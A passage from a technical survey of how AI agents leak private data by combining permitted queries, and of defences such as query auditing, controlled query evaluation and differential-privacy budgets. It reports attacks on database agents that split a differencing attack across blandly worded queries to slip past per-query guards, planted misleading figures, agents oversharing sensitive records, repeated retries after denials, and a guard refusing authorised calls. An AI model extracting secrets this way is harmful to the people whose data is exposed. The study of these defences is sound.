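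The main leak rate doesn't separate facts revealed by one query from facts revealed only by several together. Since the untrained model named the company in so many of its queries, some of its leaks probably came from single queries that revealed too much. But both penalties contributed to the reduction when the researchers tested them separately, which suggests that some leaks also came from combining queries.

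There is also a risk that the agent merely learned to fool one observer. The same model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, wrote the list of private facts, labelled the classifier's training data, and served as observer and judge. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation on 100 chains with Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge:

| Version of the agent | Leaks found with StepFun-3.5-Flash | Leaks found with Claude Opus 4.7 |
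|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3% | 52.0% |
| Trained for research only | 49.7% | 75.7% |
| Trained with the privacy penalty | 7.3% | 14.3% |

The order is the same, so the training's effect is not limited to one model. The rates may be higher because a stronger inquirer extracts more from the same queries, or because Opus is more lenient in judging what counts as a match.

A prompt warning the untrained model about leaks lowered its leakage rate only to 25.5%, mostly by making it search less. Deleting every named entity from the queries worked better in combination with the privacy training, reducing leakage to 1.1%, but the share of chains solved fell to 52.6%. Gurung and colleagues describe their setting as a stress test that gives something like an upper bound. Their observer sees every query for a single task, while a real search provider would often see queries from many users and tasks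 mixed together.

### What agents read without needing it

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier step, the data that an agent takes in. Each of its 1,182 cases can be completed with a minimum set of data that the researchers fixed in advance. For example, an agent that needs two laboratory results can request only those two fields or the whole patient record, which includes a national identity number and a home address. Nobody attacks the agent or asks it to collect more than it needs.

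All ten agents took in sensitive data they didn't need, at rates ranging from 6.77% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally over-collected more, with a rank correlation of 0.818. Llama's low rate partly reflects its limited ability, since it completed only 54.48% of the tasks. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-collected in only 20.56% of cases. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

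After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked it a question designed to draw out a particular sensitive fact. Agents disclosed the fact in 16.67% to 57.53% of cases. On average, 13.04% of all cases ended in disclosure even though the researchers had detected no unnecessary data in the agent's tool results, so the disclosure rate can't be attributed to over-collection alone.

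Most of *PrivacyPeek* concerns whole items that an agent shouldn't have opened, but one of its seven categories concerns inference. In this category, the agent retrieves evidence it doesn't need, such as an itemised list of purchases, that supports a sensitive conclusion, such as a pregnancy. When asked afterwards, agents disclosed the conclusion in 53.29% of these cases on average, the highest rate of any category, while the lowest averaged 9.45%. The agent may not have drawn the conclusion until someone asked, but anyone who can question it after a task can still get inferences that its original answer didn't contain.

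An instruction to avoid unnecessary data reduced over-collection by 3.73 to 12.69 percentage points in the five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, but more than half of the over-collection remained in every agent. Confidentiality notices in the data were even less reliable. Five agents disclosed information at least three percentage points more often in cases with these notices than in cases without them, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The researchers recommend restricting what the tools return, because the agent has already read any data that is later removed from its context.

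### Whether leaks build up over a long run

If permitted items add up to secrets, longer runs should leak more. The evidence for this is weak. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, followed groups of agents through 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. They tracked one protected value per scenario over as many as twenty turns. Across 970 runs, they counted 311 first disclosures:

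| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

About 60% of first disclosures came in the second and third turns, and one-third came later. The risk per turn didn't increase as the agents exchanged more information.

The type of turn mattered much more. The researchers scripted each turn after the first as one of several types, such as a handoff or a request for justification. Agents made a disclosure in 25.9% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, and in at most 2.7% of the turns of any other type. The timing in the table therefore probably depends partly on where the script placed the confirmation requests.

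Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested directly whether anyone could infer the protected value from a channel that hadn't disclosed it, from two such channels together, or from the combined views of two agents. An automated judge flagged 550 of 179,098 checks, but manual review rejected every flag. The supposed evidence was often the same wrong value appearing in two places.

The zero differs from the 88.6% in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* because that benchmark uses scenarios designed so that the fragments add up to the secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram's scenarios weren't designed that way, and their protected values include account numbers and other identifiers, which surrounding text rarely implies. The zero suggests that ordinary office traffic doesn't often contain enough information to infer a secret, but it doesn't show that an agent would miss a conclusion when the evidence for it is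 there.

The researchers compared a pair of agents with larger groups arranged as a star, a hierarchy or a network of equals. Secrets reached more places in the larger groups, but the share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The share in which the value reached an added agent rose from zero for the pair, which had no added agents, to as much as 52.2% for the seven-agent hierarchy. In networks of equals, the number of agents made little difference to this share. Without an adversary, it was 45.6% for four agents and 44.7% for ten.

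One proposed filter checks who is about to receive each protected value. It reduced the remaining leaks from 96.7% to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, while a filter that redacted everything sensitive preserved only 20.5%. Nearly all the remaining leaks were values that the filter's detector had missed. Such a filter would have more difficulty preventing inference, because the messages that carry the fragments contain no protected value to detect.

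Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that trajectory length had only a weak effect. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in which agents work with email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on several candidates. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included a background check note about an applicant's 2017 misdemeanour. This is oversharing rather than inference, because the agent copied a complete item from its source.

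Each of the 12 agents combined a model with a framework, the software that runs the model's loop of tool calls. In a single run of each task, leakage ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. These rates overstate ordinary risk because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked and worded the instructions to encourage excessive detail, for example by asking for text that the recipient could use without further editing. The agents leaked obviously sensitive items less often, disclosing 17.1% of credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences.

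Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks that leaked at least once by 4 to 19 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the share rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. If every task had the same independent risk of leaking on each run, about 86% would have leaked at least once in five runs. Leaks therefore depend mostly on the task, not on chance differences between runs.

### Why length matters less than the choice of requests

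The six studies differ in whether a leak requires someone to combine items and whether anyone is trying to obtain the secret.

| Study | Does a leak require combination? | Is anyone after the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* | Yes | No |
| Patil and colleagues | Yes | Yes, an attacker with a correct plan |
| Gurung and colleagues | Sometimes | Yes, but the observer only reads the queries |
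| Zhang and colleagues | In one category of seven | No, until a question after the task |
| Ogundoyin and Ikram | No, and separate tests for it found none | In some of the runs |
| Guo and colleagues | No | No, but the instructions encourage excessive detail |

The first two studies, the inference category in *PrivacyPeek*, and an unknown share of the leaks in *MosaicLeaks* bear most directly on the inference problem. The two studies that examined length mainly measured the disclosure of whole items. An agent can copy a salary into an email as soon as it has read it, so there is little reason to expect the risk to rise with every further step.

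Even for inference, the length of a series of requests is a poor guide to how much it reveals. The manager who isolated Dana's salary with a grid of her colleagues needed seven particular totals, and repeating the first request a hundred times would have told him nothing more. In ordinary work, most of an agent's later calls are probably like those repetitions or concern something unrelated. An attacker can instead choose each request to supply a missing piece, as the attacker in Patil and colleagues' experiment did by following its plan. The weak effect of length is therefore reassuring about agents doing routine work, but gives little reason to trust a long series of requests from someone looking for a secret. None of the six studies tested an attacker who had to devise their own plan and could spread their questions over many sessions.

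## Query auditing: deciding each request in the light of all earlier ones

The two totals that together reveal Dana's salary are each acceptable alone, so a control can stop the manager only if it considers the first total when he asks for the second. Query auditing does this. The database logs each inquirer's queries and the answers, and a program called an auditor works out what the answers reveal together.

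In the university lecture *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes two versions of the task. An offline auditor checks whether a finished list of queries and answers revealed anything forbidden. An online auditor takes queries one at a time and decides whether answering the latest would reveal something forbidden, given the earlier answers. If the company reviews its payroll log every month, it can discover that the manager could calculate Dana's salary, but by then he has the figure. An online auditor would have refused his second request.

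Offline auditing can still help an owner find leaks and trace who was in a position to exploit them. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) studies it for SQL, the standard database language. The owner defines a forbidden view, such as the table that links names to salaries, and the auditor decides whether a batch of past queries is suspicious with respect to that view. The paper compares several definitions of "suspicious", which trade off how reliably an auditor detects disclosure against how fast it can run. One definition allows a fast auditor for a large class of queries, and an owner can also use that auditor online.

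### The auditor for sums

The classic auditor for totals is Audit Expert, by Chin and Özsoyoglu. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, describe how it works:

1. Write each answered query as a row of numbers with one column per person. Enter 1 if the query covers that person and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Add the new query as another row.
3. Simplify the rows by adding and subtracting multiples of one another until they reach a standard form.
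4. If any row now has a non-zero entry in only one column, some combination of the totals isolates that person, so refuse the new query.

For the manager's two requests, the calculation takes one subtraction:

| | Each of the ten colleagues | Dana | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second request | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second minus first | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has a single non-zero entry, under Dana, so the auditor refuses the second request.

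It also stops the attack in which the manager arranged Dana's colleagues in a grid and asked for seven row and column totals. No salary can be worked out from any six of those totals, so the auditor answers the first six he asks for, whatever their order. It refuses the seventh because he could then combine the totals so that every other salary cancels out, leaving four times Dana's. A limit on overlap between queries would have allowed all seven.

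Li and colleagues report that auditing each new query takes at most on the order of n² operations, where n is the number of records. A company of twenty people would therefore need very little computation per query.

In a small database, though, the auditor eventually runs out of new totals it can safely give. Twenty independent totals would determine all twenty salaries, so it can give at most nineteen. After that, it can allow only totals that the inquirer could already calculate from earlier answers. What a manager can find out therefore depends on what he asked before, and a few idle questions in January may make the design team's cost unavailable in June. This matters less in large databases, where *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor for sums needs to refuse few queries.

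### When the inquirer knows the possible values

Audit Expert treats a protected value as if it could be any number. Suppose everyone knows that nobody at the company earns less than 40,000, and the payroll tool reports a total of 165,000 for four people. None of the four can earn more than 45,000, because the other three earn at least 120,000 between them. This single permitted query places all four salaries within a range of 5,000, but Audit Expert records it only as a row with four ones and reports no problem.

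Li and colleagues call this interval-based inference. An auditor detects it by calculating the lowest and highest salary each person could have, given all the answers and the known limits, and refuses the query if anyone's range is narrower than the owner's tolerance. This takes two linear programs per person. For a given number of queries, the running time grows roughly as n^5.5, compared with n² for Audit Expert. The HR tool can easily solve its forty small linear programs, but a database with a million records would need a different method.

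Yes-or-no data are harder still. Shmatikov gives an example with four secrets, w, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1. An inquirer learns three counts:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

The last two equations show that x equals y, so the first becomes 2x + w = 1. If the secrets could be any numbers, x might be 0.3 and w 0.4, and Audit Expert would detect no disclosure. Because the secrets can only be 0 or 1, x must be 0. Then y is also 0, and w and z are both 1, so the three counts reveal everyone's secret.

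Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that deciding whether a set of such counts determines anyone's value is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) extended the analysis to other statistics on data with finitely many possible values. They identified all the kinds of query that an auditor can check efficiently and showed that every other kind is about as hard as the Boolean case, assuming a conjecture about a related class of problems.

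These results concern the worst case as databases grow. With twenty employees, there are only about a million combinations of yes and no, and a program can try them all. Restricting the queries also helps. Li and colleagues showed that auditing sums of whole numbers becomes tractable if every query covers consecutive records in one fixed order, such as everyone hired between two dates.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also found a quick test that errs towards refusing. Suppose each person with a "yes" has a counterpart with a "no" who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal either of them. But an auditor must look at the secret values to find these pairs, and a decision based on those values can reveal them.

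### How refusals leak

Audit Expert's refusals leak nothing, because its matrix records which people are in each query, not what they earn. The manager could build the same matrix himself and predict every decision. For many other statistics, whether an answer is safe depends on the data values.

Suppose the HR tool also reports the most sick days anyone in a group has taken. For a team of five that includes Dana, the answer is 10. The manager then asks about the other four. If the answer is 10 again, the manager still doesn't know Dana's number. If it is lower, Dana must be the one who took 10 days. An auditor that looks up the true answer and refuses only when it would reveal someone's number will refuse only in the second case. The manager can therefore infer from a refusal that Dana took 10 days.

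An auditor can leak information even if its underlying rule is correct. Shmatikov presents a test by Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan for checking a finished log of maximum queries. Each person's ceiling is the lowest maximum among the queries that cover them. A query exposes someone's value if its maximum equals their ceiling and everyone else in the query has a lower ceiling. If the maximum for Ann and Ben is 9 and the maximum for Ann and Carl is 4, Ann's ceiling is 4, so the 9 must be Ben's. The 4 could belong to either Ann or Carl. The test reliably finds breaches in a log, but if an online auditor applies it to the true answer before deciding whether to release that answer, the decision leaks information.

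Shmatikov's lecture includes two more examples from Kobbi Nissim. In one, the auditor answers that three values sum to 15, then refuses to give their maximum. The maximum would identify someone's value only if all three were equal, so the inquirer learns from the refusal that each is 5.

In the other example, every value lies between 0 and 100, and a breach occurs if the inquirer learns any value to within one unit. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two values, from which the inquirer can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then reports that the second and third values add up to 50. The second value therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. The auditor failed to consider its earlier refusal when it judged the second query. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes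 an auditor that calculates everything a refusal reveals and takes it into account in later decisions.

### Simulatable auditing

Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a more direct remedy in 2005. They call an auditor simulatable if the inquirer could have predicted its decision. Such an auditor may use only what the inquirer already has, which is the past queries, the answers already given and the wording of the new query. This rules out using the true answer to the new query or any other data that the inquirer hasn't seen.

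This closes the leak because the decision is the same for every state of the data that fits what the inquirer already knows, so a refusal can't rule any of those states out.

Such an auditor can consider every answer that the new query could have, given the history, and refuse if any of them would expose someone. In the sick-days example, the maximum for the other four might be 10 or lower. A lower answer would expose Dana, so the auditor always refuses, and the manager can't tell whether she took 10 days or none.

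Many of these refusals are needless. If each of the five was equally likely to have taken the most sick days, and there were no ties, the true answer would have been harmless four times out of five. The problem is worse in Nissim's example with the sum of 15. The auditor must always refuse because the maximum could be 5, even though every other answer would leave all three values undetermined.

Kenthapadi and his co-authors therefore also proposed a probabilistic definition of a breach, which covers partial compromise. For each person and each small range of values, it compares the probability that the person's value lies in that range before any queries with the probability once the inquirer has the answers. A breach occurs if the two differ too much. If the manager initially gave a 10% chance that Dana earned between 70,000 and 75,000, and the answers raised it to 60%, that would probably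 count as a breach even though he doesn't know her exact salary.

This definition is stricter in that it counts good estimates as breaches, which older forms of auditing did not, as Adam and Wortmann noted in 1989. But it also lets an auditor estimate how likely an answer is to do harm and accept a very small risk, so the remote possibility that three values are exactly equal no longer forces a refusal by itself. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that sums can be audited this way without refusals leaking information, and Nabar and colleagues later developed efficient auditors for maxima and for mixtures of maxima and minima.

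The weak point is the starting probability, because the auditor has to assume a distribution for the data and treat it as what the inquirer believes. A manager who once saw Dana's job advertisement starts from a much narrower range than the auditor assumes.

### Controlled query evaluation

Arithmetic is enough for auditing totals, but auditing queries that return records or facts requires rules of inference. Yip and Levitt, in *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, wrote six such rules for databases that return individual records. To illustrate one of them, suppose a manager asks for the pay grades of everyone in legal and finance, without names, and every grade returned is 7. If he then asks for the names of the legal team, he can infer that everyone on that list is on grade 7, although no answer has linked a name to a grade.

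Yip and Levitt's system compares each new query with all of the user's earlier queries and the records they returned, and repeats the process whenever it finds a new inference. If two users appear to be cooperating, it examines their queries together. Yip and Levitt say that detection at this level inevitably takes a lot of computation, and they consider it practical when users retrieve a small share of the database.

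Controlled query evaluation, which goes back to a 1983 paper by Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, explicitly models what the inquirer knows. *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) sets out the modern form. The owner writes down the secrets and the inquirer's assumed prior knowledge as logical sentences. The system adds each answer it gives to that knowledge. Before it answers a query, a component called the censor checks whether the knowledge and the new answer together would imply a secret.

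Biskup's example is the health record of a patient, Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The inquirer knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The secret is the combination of low workload and high costs. When he asks about the arm, the system answers truthfully, and he can infer only the low workload. When he asks about the leg, a truthful answer would let him infer the high costs as well, and he would know the secret. The censor can then respond in one of three ways.

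**Refusal.** The censor refuses if either "yes" or "no" would reveal a secret, unless the inquirer already knows the answer. Checking both possibilities makes the refusal independent of the truth, so Lisa's inquirer would get the same refusal if her leg were fine. This is essentially the idea behind simulatable auditing, and it has the same drawback. Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows both the list of secrets and the censor's algorithm, so if the censor checked only the true answer, the user could infer a secret from a refusal.

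**Lying.** The censor says that Lisa's leg is not broken. The inquirer can't tell a lie from the truth, so the censor needs to check only the true answer, but it must avoid contradicting itself later. Suppose it is secret whether Dana is leaving the company and whether Omar is, and the censor truthfully confirms that at least one of them is. If it is then asked about each of them, it must deny that Dana is leaving and deny that Omar is, which contradicts its first answer. A lying censor therefore has to protect the statement that at least one secret is true, even if the owner doesn't mind people knowing it.

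In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Known Policies by Combining Lying and Refusal*, Biskup and Bonatti (2002) let the censor lie when the lie is harmless and refuse when it isn't. With both options, the system can confirm that either Dana or Omar is leaving. If the manager then asks about Dana, the censor refuses, because "yes" would reveal that she is leaving and "no" would imply that Omar is, and both facts are secret.

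Biskup states the same guarantee for all three methods. Whatever the data and the sequence of queries, each secret is false in some other possible database that fits the inquirer's prior knowledge and would have produced the same answers. The guarantee depends on the owner having correctly listed what the inquirer knows beforehand.

It also depends on a logic in which a program can decide what follows from what. For relational databases, Biskup restricts queries and policies to a class of formulas that allow this, and he reports that standard theorem provers still slow the system down. *Controlled Query Evaluation in DL-Lite through Epistemic Protection Policies (Extended Abstract)*, by Cima, Lembo and colleagues, continues work on the approach with a new language for stating what a system should protect when it answers queries using formal background knowledge.

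### Auditing the queries of an agent

Such an auditor could help protect the databases that companies now connect to AI agents. *Data Agents Under Attack* found that these agents' guards check one query at a time. In the study's example, an attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions and then for the total in all regions except North, which has only one taxpayer. Subtracting the second total from the first reveals what that taxpayer paid, and Audit Expert was built to catch this kind of subtraction.

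The study tested two versions of the attack, 25 times each on every system. In one version, the attacker chose the queries, and in the other, he gave the agent a general objective and let it plan them. The table shows success rates for two commercial services and for DB-GPT, an open-source system, running on four models.

| System | Attacker chooses the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
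| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| BigQuery's conversational agent | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |

Each success adds four percentage points, so small differences mean little. But on DB-GPT, all four models were easier to exploit when the attacker split his objective across several queries than when he stated it in one request, although for DeepSeek-V3.2 the difference was a single success. The models may have recognised the objective as suspicious when one request stated it in full. That offers some protection, but it depends on how a request looks, so an attacker can get around it by wording his queries blandly. An auditor would refuse the query that completes the subtraction, however innocent it sounded. *Data Agents Under Attack* likewise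 recommends controls that track the total information released over the session.

Auditing fits best where a tool offers a few fixed kinds of query about a known set of values. The payroll tool, for example, gives only totals, and each request lists the people to include. If the assistant could write any SQL query, it could ask for the total salary of everyone who earns more than 70,000. Who belongs to that group depends on the salaries, so the auditor would have to consult protected data even to fill in its row of zeros and ones, and its refusals could then leak some of that data.

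The log has to group queries by the person who receives the answers. If every manager reaches the payroll tool through one shared account, the auditor can either treat them all as one person, and soon have to refuse further queries, or start a new log for each session, and lose the earlier answers it needs to judge new queries.

The auditor should also run inside the tool, where it can withhold a value before the model reads it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examined what models do when someone tries to extract a protected value already in their context. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials. In 27 of those, the model quoted the value while declining the request.

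Auditing lacks a model of which conclusions follow from the contents of the assistant's calendars and emails. In the pregnancy case that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent retrieves purchases of prenatal vitamins, maternity clothing and baby furniture, but none of the results contains the conclusion. To score such cases, the researchers had to specify in advance which items counted as evidence in each case and what conclusion they supported. An auditor would need the same information for every conclusion that anyone might draw from any text. Controlled query evaluation can include this knowledge among the sentences that the inquirer is assumed to know, but nobody can write them all down. Many wouldn't be strict implications either, since people also buy baby furniture as presents.

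A language model could fill the gap by reading the history and judging what it reveals. It would recognise what prenatal vitamins imply without needing a rule. However, in the experiment in which agents saw a list of sensitive combinations along with past queries, only GPT-5 gained much from them. Models that make access decisions themselves also tend to allow too much or refuse too much. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that translate questions into SQL under role-based permissions, and found that those that leaked less tended to refuse too much. A model auditing text may well be better than no auditor, but it offers nothing like Biskup's guarantee. If it reads the protected text before deciding, its refusals can also leak information, as those of the auditor for maxima can.

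### What an agent does with a refusal or a lie

An agent often tries again after a refusal, which the classical theory treats as the end of a query. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents in restricted environments and found that runs that hit the block on network access averaged 10.5 denials each. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls covering only 141 distinct actions when the guard gave no reason for its denials.

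These retries only waste effort under a simulatable auditor, because the agent could have predicted every refusal. But if the auditor uses the true answers to decide what to refuse, each variant the agent tries may reveal a little more. An agent that varies its query ten times to get past an obstacle could then collect, without meaning to, the kind of evidence that Nissim's inquirer collected on purpose.

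Explaining a denial makes agents behave better. When denials came with reasons, Qwen3.5-2B's blocked calls fell to 144 for 104 actions. Across all the models in *LEANGUARD*, the share of denied actions from which agents recovered rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, where recovering means meeting the missing requirement and trying again. *Environment Steering* (2026) goes further by returning the rule that the call broke and the data the agent should use to build a corrected call.

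An auditor has to be careful when explaining a refusal, because a reason can disclose as much as an answer. "Refused because Dana's figure is the highest" reveals hidden data, and a vaguer reason that depends on that data has the same fault. Simulatable auditing can explain its decisions in full, because they rest only on what the inquirer already has. For example, the payroll tool could tell the assistant that this total and an earlier one would together isolate one person, and suggest asking for a whole department.

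It matters more whether the agent has another way to finish its task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that agents in simulated customer service still succeeded in 76.5% of airline runs and 82.4% of retail runs in which the guard had denied a call. Many of those denials were for problems the agent could fix, such as a missing confirmation from the customer. The figures in *TACT-Bench* (2026) are a better guide to needless refusals. One of its guards blocked 147 authorised calls across 101 runs of harmless tasks and never approved them, and 100 of those runs failed. Neither guard was a query auditor, but a simulatable auditor's needless refusals would be like those in *TACT-Bench*. If the assistant needs one team's total and the auditor will never release it, no confirmation will help.

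Lying avoids both the retries and the dead end because the agent gets an answer, but the agent then acts on that false answer. Suppose Dana's medical leave is secret and a manager asks the assistant to assign someone to a client deadline in March. If the leave system returns a false answer that Dana is available, the assistant may give her the work, email the client and enter her name in the project plan. The falsehood is then in three more places, with nothing to mark it as false. After a refusal, the assistant could at least ask the manager or choose somebody else.

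Agents aren't good at catching false data either. *Data Agents Under Attack* planted misleading figures and rules where agents would find them. The open-source system DeepAnalyze reported a figure within 10% of the attacker's target in 71% of cases. The rate was 31% for DB-GPT and 23% for LAMBDA. A database that gave false answers to protect a secret would presumably mislead agents about as often.

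The guarantee for lying also covers only what the censor controls. An agent can compare the leave system with Dana's calendar, and if the two disagree, it may work out the secret and that the leave system gave a false answer. Preventing this would require every tool the agent can reach to return the same false information.

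## Limits on the total disclosed: counts, noise and disclosure budgets

An auditor has to work out what a series of answers reveals, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for calendars and emails. The owner can instead cap the total that an inquirer may learn, without predicting what the inquirer will conclude. The system counts each release toward the cap and stops releasing information when it reaches the cap.

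### Counting records

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of records a user can read. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, any collection of more than 300 out of 1,000 records is sensitive. The owner divides the records into ten blocks of 100 and gives each user access to three blocks. Ordinary permissions then enforce the limit, so the system doesn't have to track what anyone has read.

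The scheme may deny a user a record he legitimately needs because it is in one of the seven blocks he can't open. If the HR assistant could read only three calendars on each manager's behalf, it couldn't find a lunch date for a team of six. Ashby and colleagues add that such a scheme is hard to run when the records or users change often.

If the owner opens all the blocks, limiting the size of each query won't protect the records, because a user could collect them a few at a time. Reviewing the logs for people who have read unusually many records doesn't solve this either. Ashby and colleagues point out that a determined adversary can easily escape notice by gathering data slowly.

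A running count catches a user who gathers records a few at a time. Ashby and colleagues describe one that Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed in 1994. The owner names a sensitive concept, such as the employees in Building 1, and decides how many of its records one user may see. The system tracks which records each user has already seen, so a record read twice counts once. It also counts records that the user requests under another description. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a list of Division A counts towards the Building 1 limit. The method handled only a single table and simple conditions, such as "division = A".

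The software that runs an agent can easily keep such a count, since it already handles every tool call. But a count gives every record the same weight, which works poorly for calendar entries.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the count with a measure of how much an answer can reveal about any one person. The system adds random noise to its answers, which Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction result had shown to be unavoidable. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, call two databases neighbours if they differ in at most one entry. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

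P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Any output that is likely with Dana's real record must therefore be almost as likely with a different record in its place. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is roughly the probability that the protection is much weaker than ε indicates.

Suppose δ is zero, and a manager who knows everyone else's salary thinks Dana is equally likely to earn 60,000 or 72,000. An answer with an ε of 0.1 can multiply the odds by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so his confidence in the right figure can rise from 50% to at most 52.5%. With an ε of 1 it could reach 73%, and with an ε of 10 it could exceed 99.99%.

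For a count, such as how many people earn more than 60,000, one person can change the true answer by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) with a scale of 1/ε is enough. At an ε of 0.1, the answer is off by 10 people on average, which hardly matters in a company of 10,000 but makes the answer useless in a company of twenty. The noise added to a total must be proportional to the largest difference that one salary can make. If salaries range from 40,000 to 140,000, the average error at an ε of 0.1 is 1,000,000, compared with the HR company's whole payroll of 1,230,000.

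Where the database is large enough, the guarantee suits agents well because no computation on the noisy answers alone can weaken it. This applies to a language model's reasoning as much as to subtraction, so the owner doesn't have to predict what the agent will do with a result. The guarantee doesn't cover other tools, though. If Dana's exact salary is in an email that the agent can read, noise in the payroll tool won't hide it.

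The guarantee weakens with every further answer. If an inquirer repeats the same count a hundred times and gets fresh noise each time, he can average the results and reduce the typical error by a factor of ten. Composition rules describe how the privacy loss accumulates. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, as do the δ values, so a hundred answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 10.

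That total allows for the case in which every answer happens to be as revealing as possible, which is very unlikely because the noise is random. Advanced composition gives a lower total in exchange for a small additional failure probability, δ̂. For k answers with the same ε, the total is

ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̂))

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ̂ = 0.00001, the first term is 1.05 and the second 4.80, so the total is about 5.85. The advantage grows with the number of answers, but for short series simple addition gives the better bound:

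| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Total by simple addition | Total by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.62 |
| 29 | 2.9 | 2.89 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 25.69 |

Even a total of 5.85 would let the manager's confidence rise from 50% to about 99.7%. To keep a hundred counts within a total of 1, the system could allot only about 0.02 to each, and the average error in each count would be 50 people.

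### Filters and odometers

These rules let the inquirer choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but he must fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. An agent can't do this, because it stops when it has found what it needs. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. He might stop after two questions or two thousand, so the total can't be fixed in advance.

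They propose two ways to track the total privacy loss. A privacy filter takes a budget at the start. After each answer it outputs "continue" or "halt", and with high probability it halts before the loss exceeds the budget. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and instead reports a running estimate that, with high probability, is at least as high as the true loss at every step.

Suppose a large company gives an agent a budget of 1 for payroll counts. The agent might use 0.02 on a rough count for each of ten departments, notice that one looks odd, and use 0.3 on a more accurate count there. The filter will then let it use the remaining 0.5. Like a simulatable auditor, the filter decides whether to halt based only on the questions and earlier answers, so a halt reveals nothing about the data.

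Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the charges in this way is valid for both filters and odometers. Putting the same charges into the advanced formula is not valid, because the formula limits the loss only at one fixed point in a series. The actual loss fluctuates with the noise, so in a long enough series it will probably exceed the limit at some moment, and an inquirer who can choose when to stop can stop then.

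A filter can still bound the total privacy loss almost as tightly as advanced composition does, with somewhat worse constants. An odometer has to be right at every step, so its bound is sometimes looser than a filter's by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the database. Rogers and colleagues showed that no odometer can avoid this gap entirely. *DDUO* (2021), which deals with checking differential privacy while a program runs, likewise concludes that choosing ε along the way doesn't loosen the bound under simple addition and loosens it only a little under advanced composition. An agent's freedom to decide as it goes is therefore not a serious obstacle to budgeting.

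### Capping what the inquirer believes

Noise is no use to someone who needs an exact answer. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, cap the inquirer's estimated knowledge instead. Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, describe a monitor that enforces such a policy with exact answers:

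1. The monitor starts with a probability for every possible value of the secret, representing what the inquirer believes.
2. When a query arrives, it calculates what he would believe after each possible answer.
3. If any of those answers would make some value more probable than the owner's threshold, it refuses the query and leaves the recorded belief unchanged.
4. Otherwise it gives the true answer and updates the belief.

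The third step makes the monitor simulatable, so its refusals reveal nothing.

In the paper's example, the secret is a person's date of birth. The inquirer believes that all 365 days and 37 possible birth years are equally likely, so his best guess has a 1 in 13,505 chance of being right. A shop that sends out birthday offers asks whether the birthday falls in the seven days starting today. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100. A "yes" would leave 259 possibilities, seven days in each of 37 years, so the monitor allows the query, and the answer is "no".

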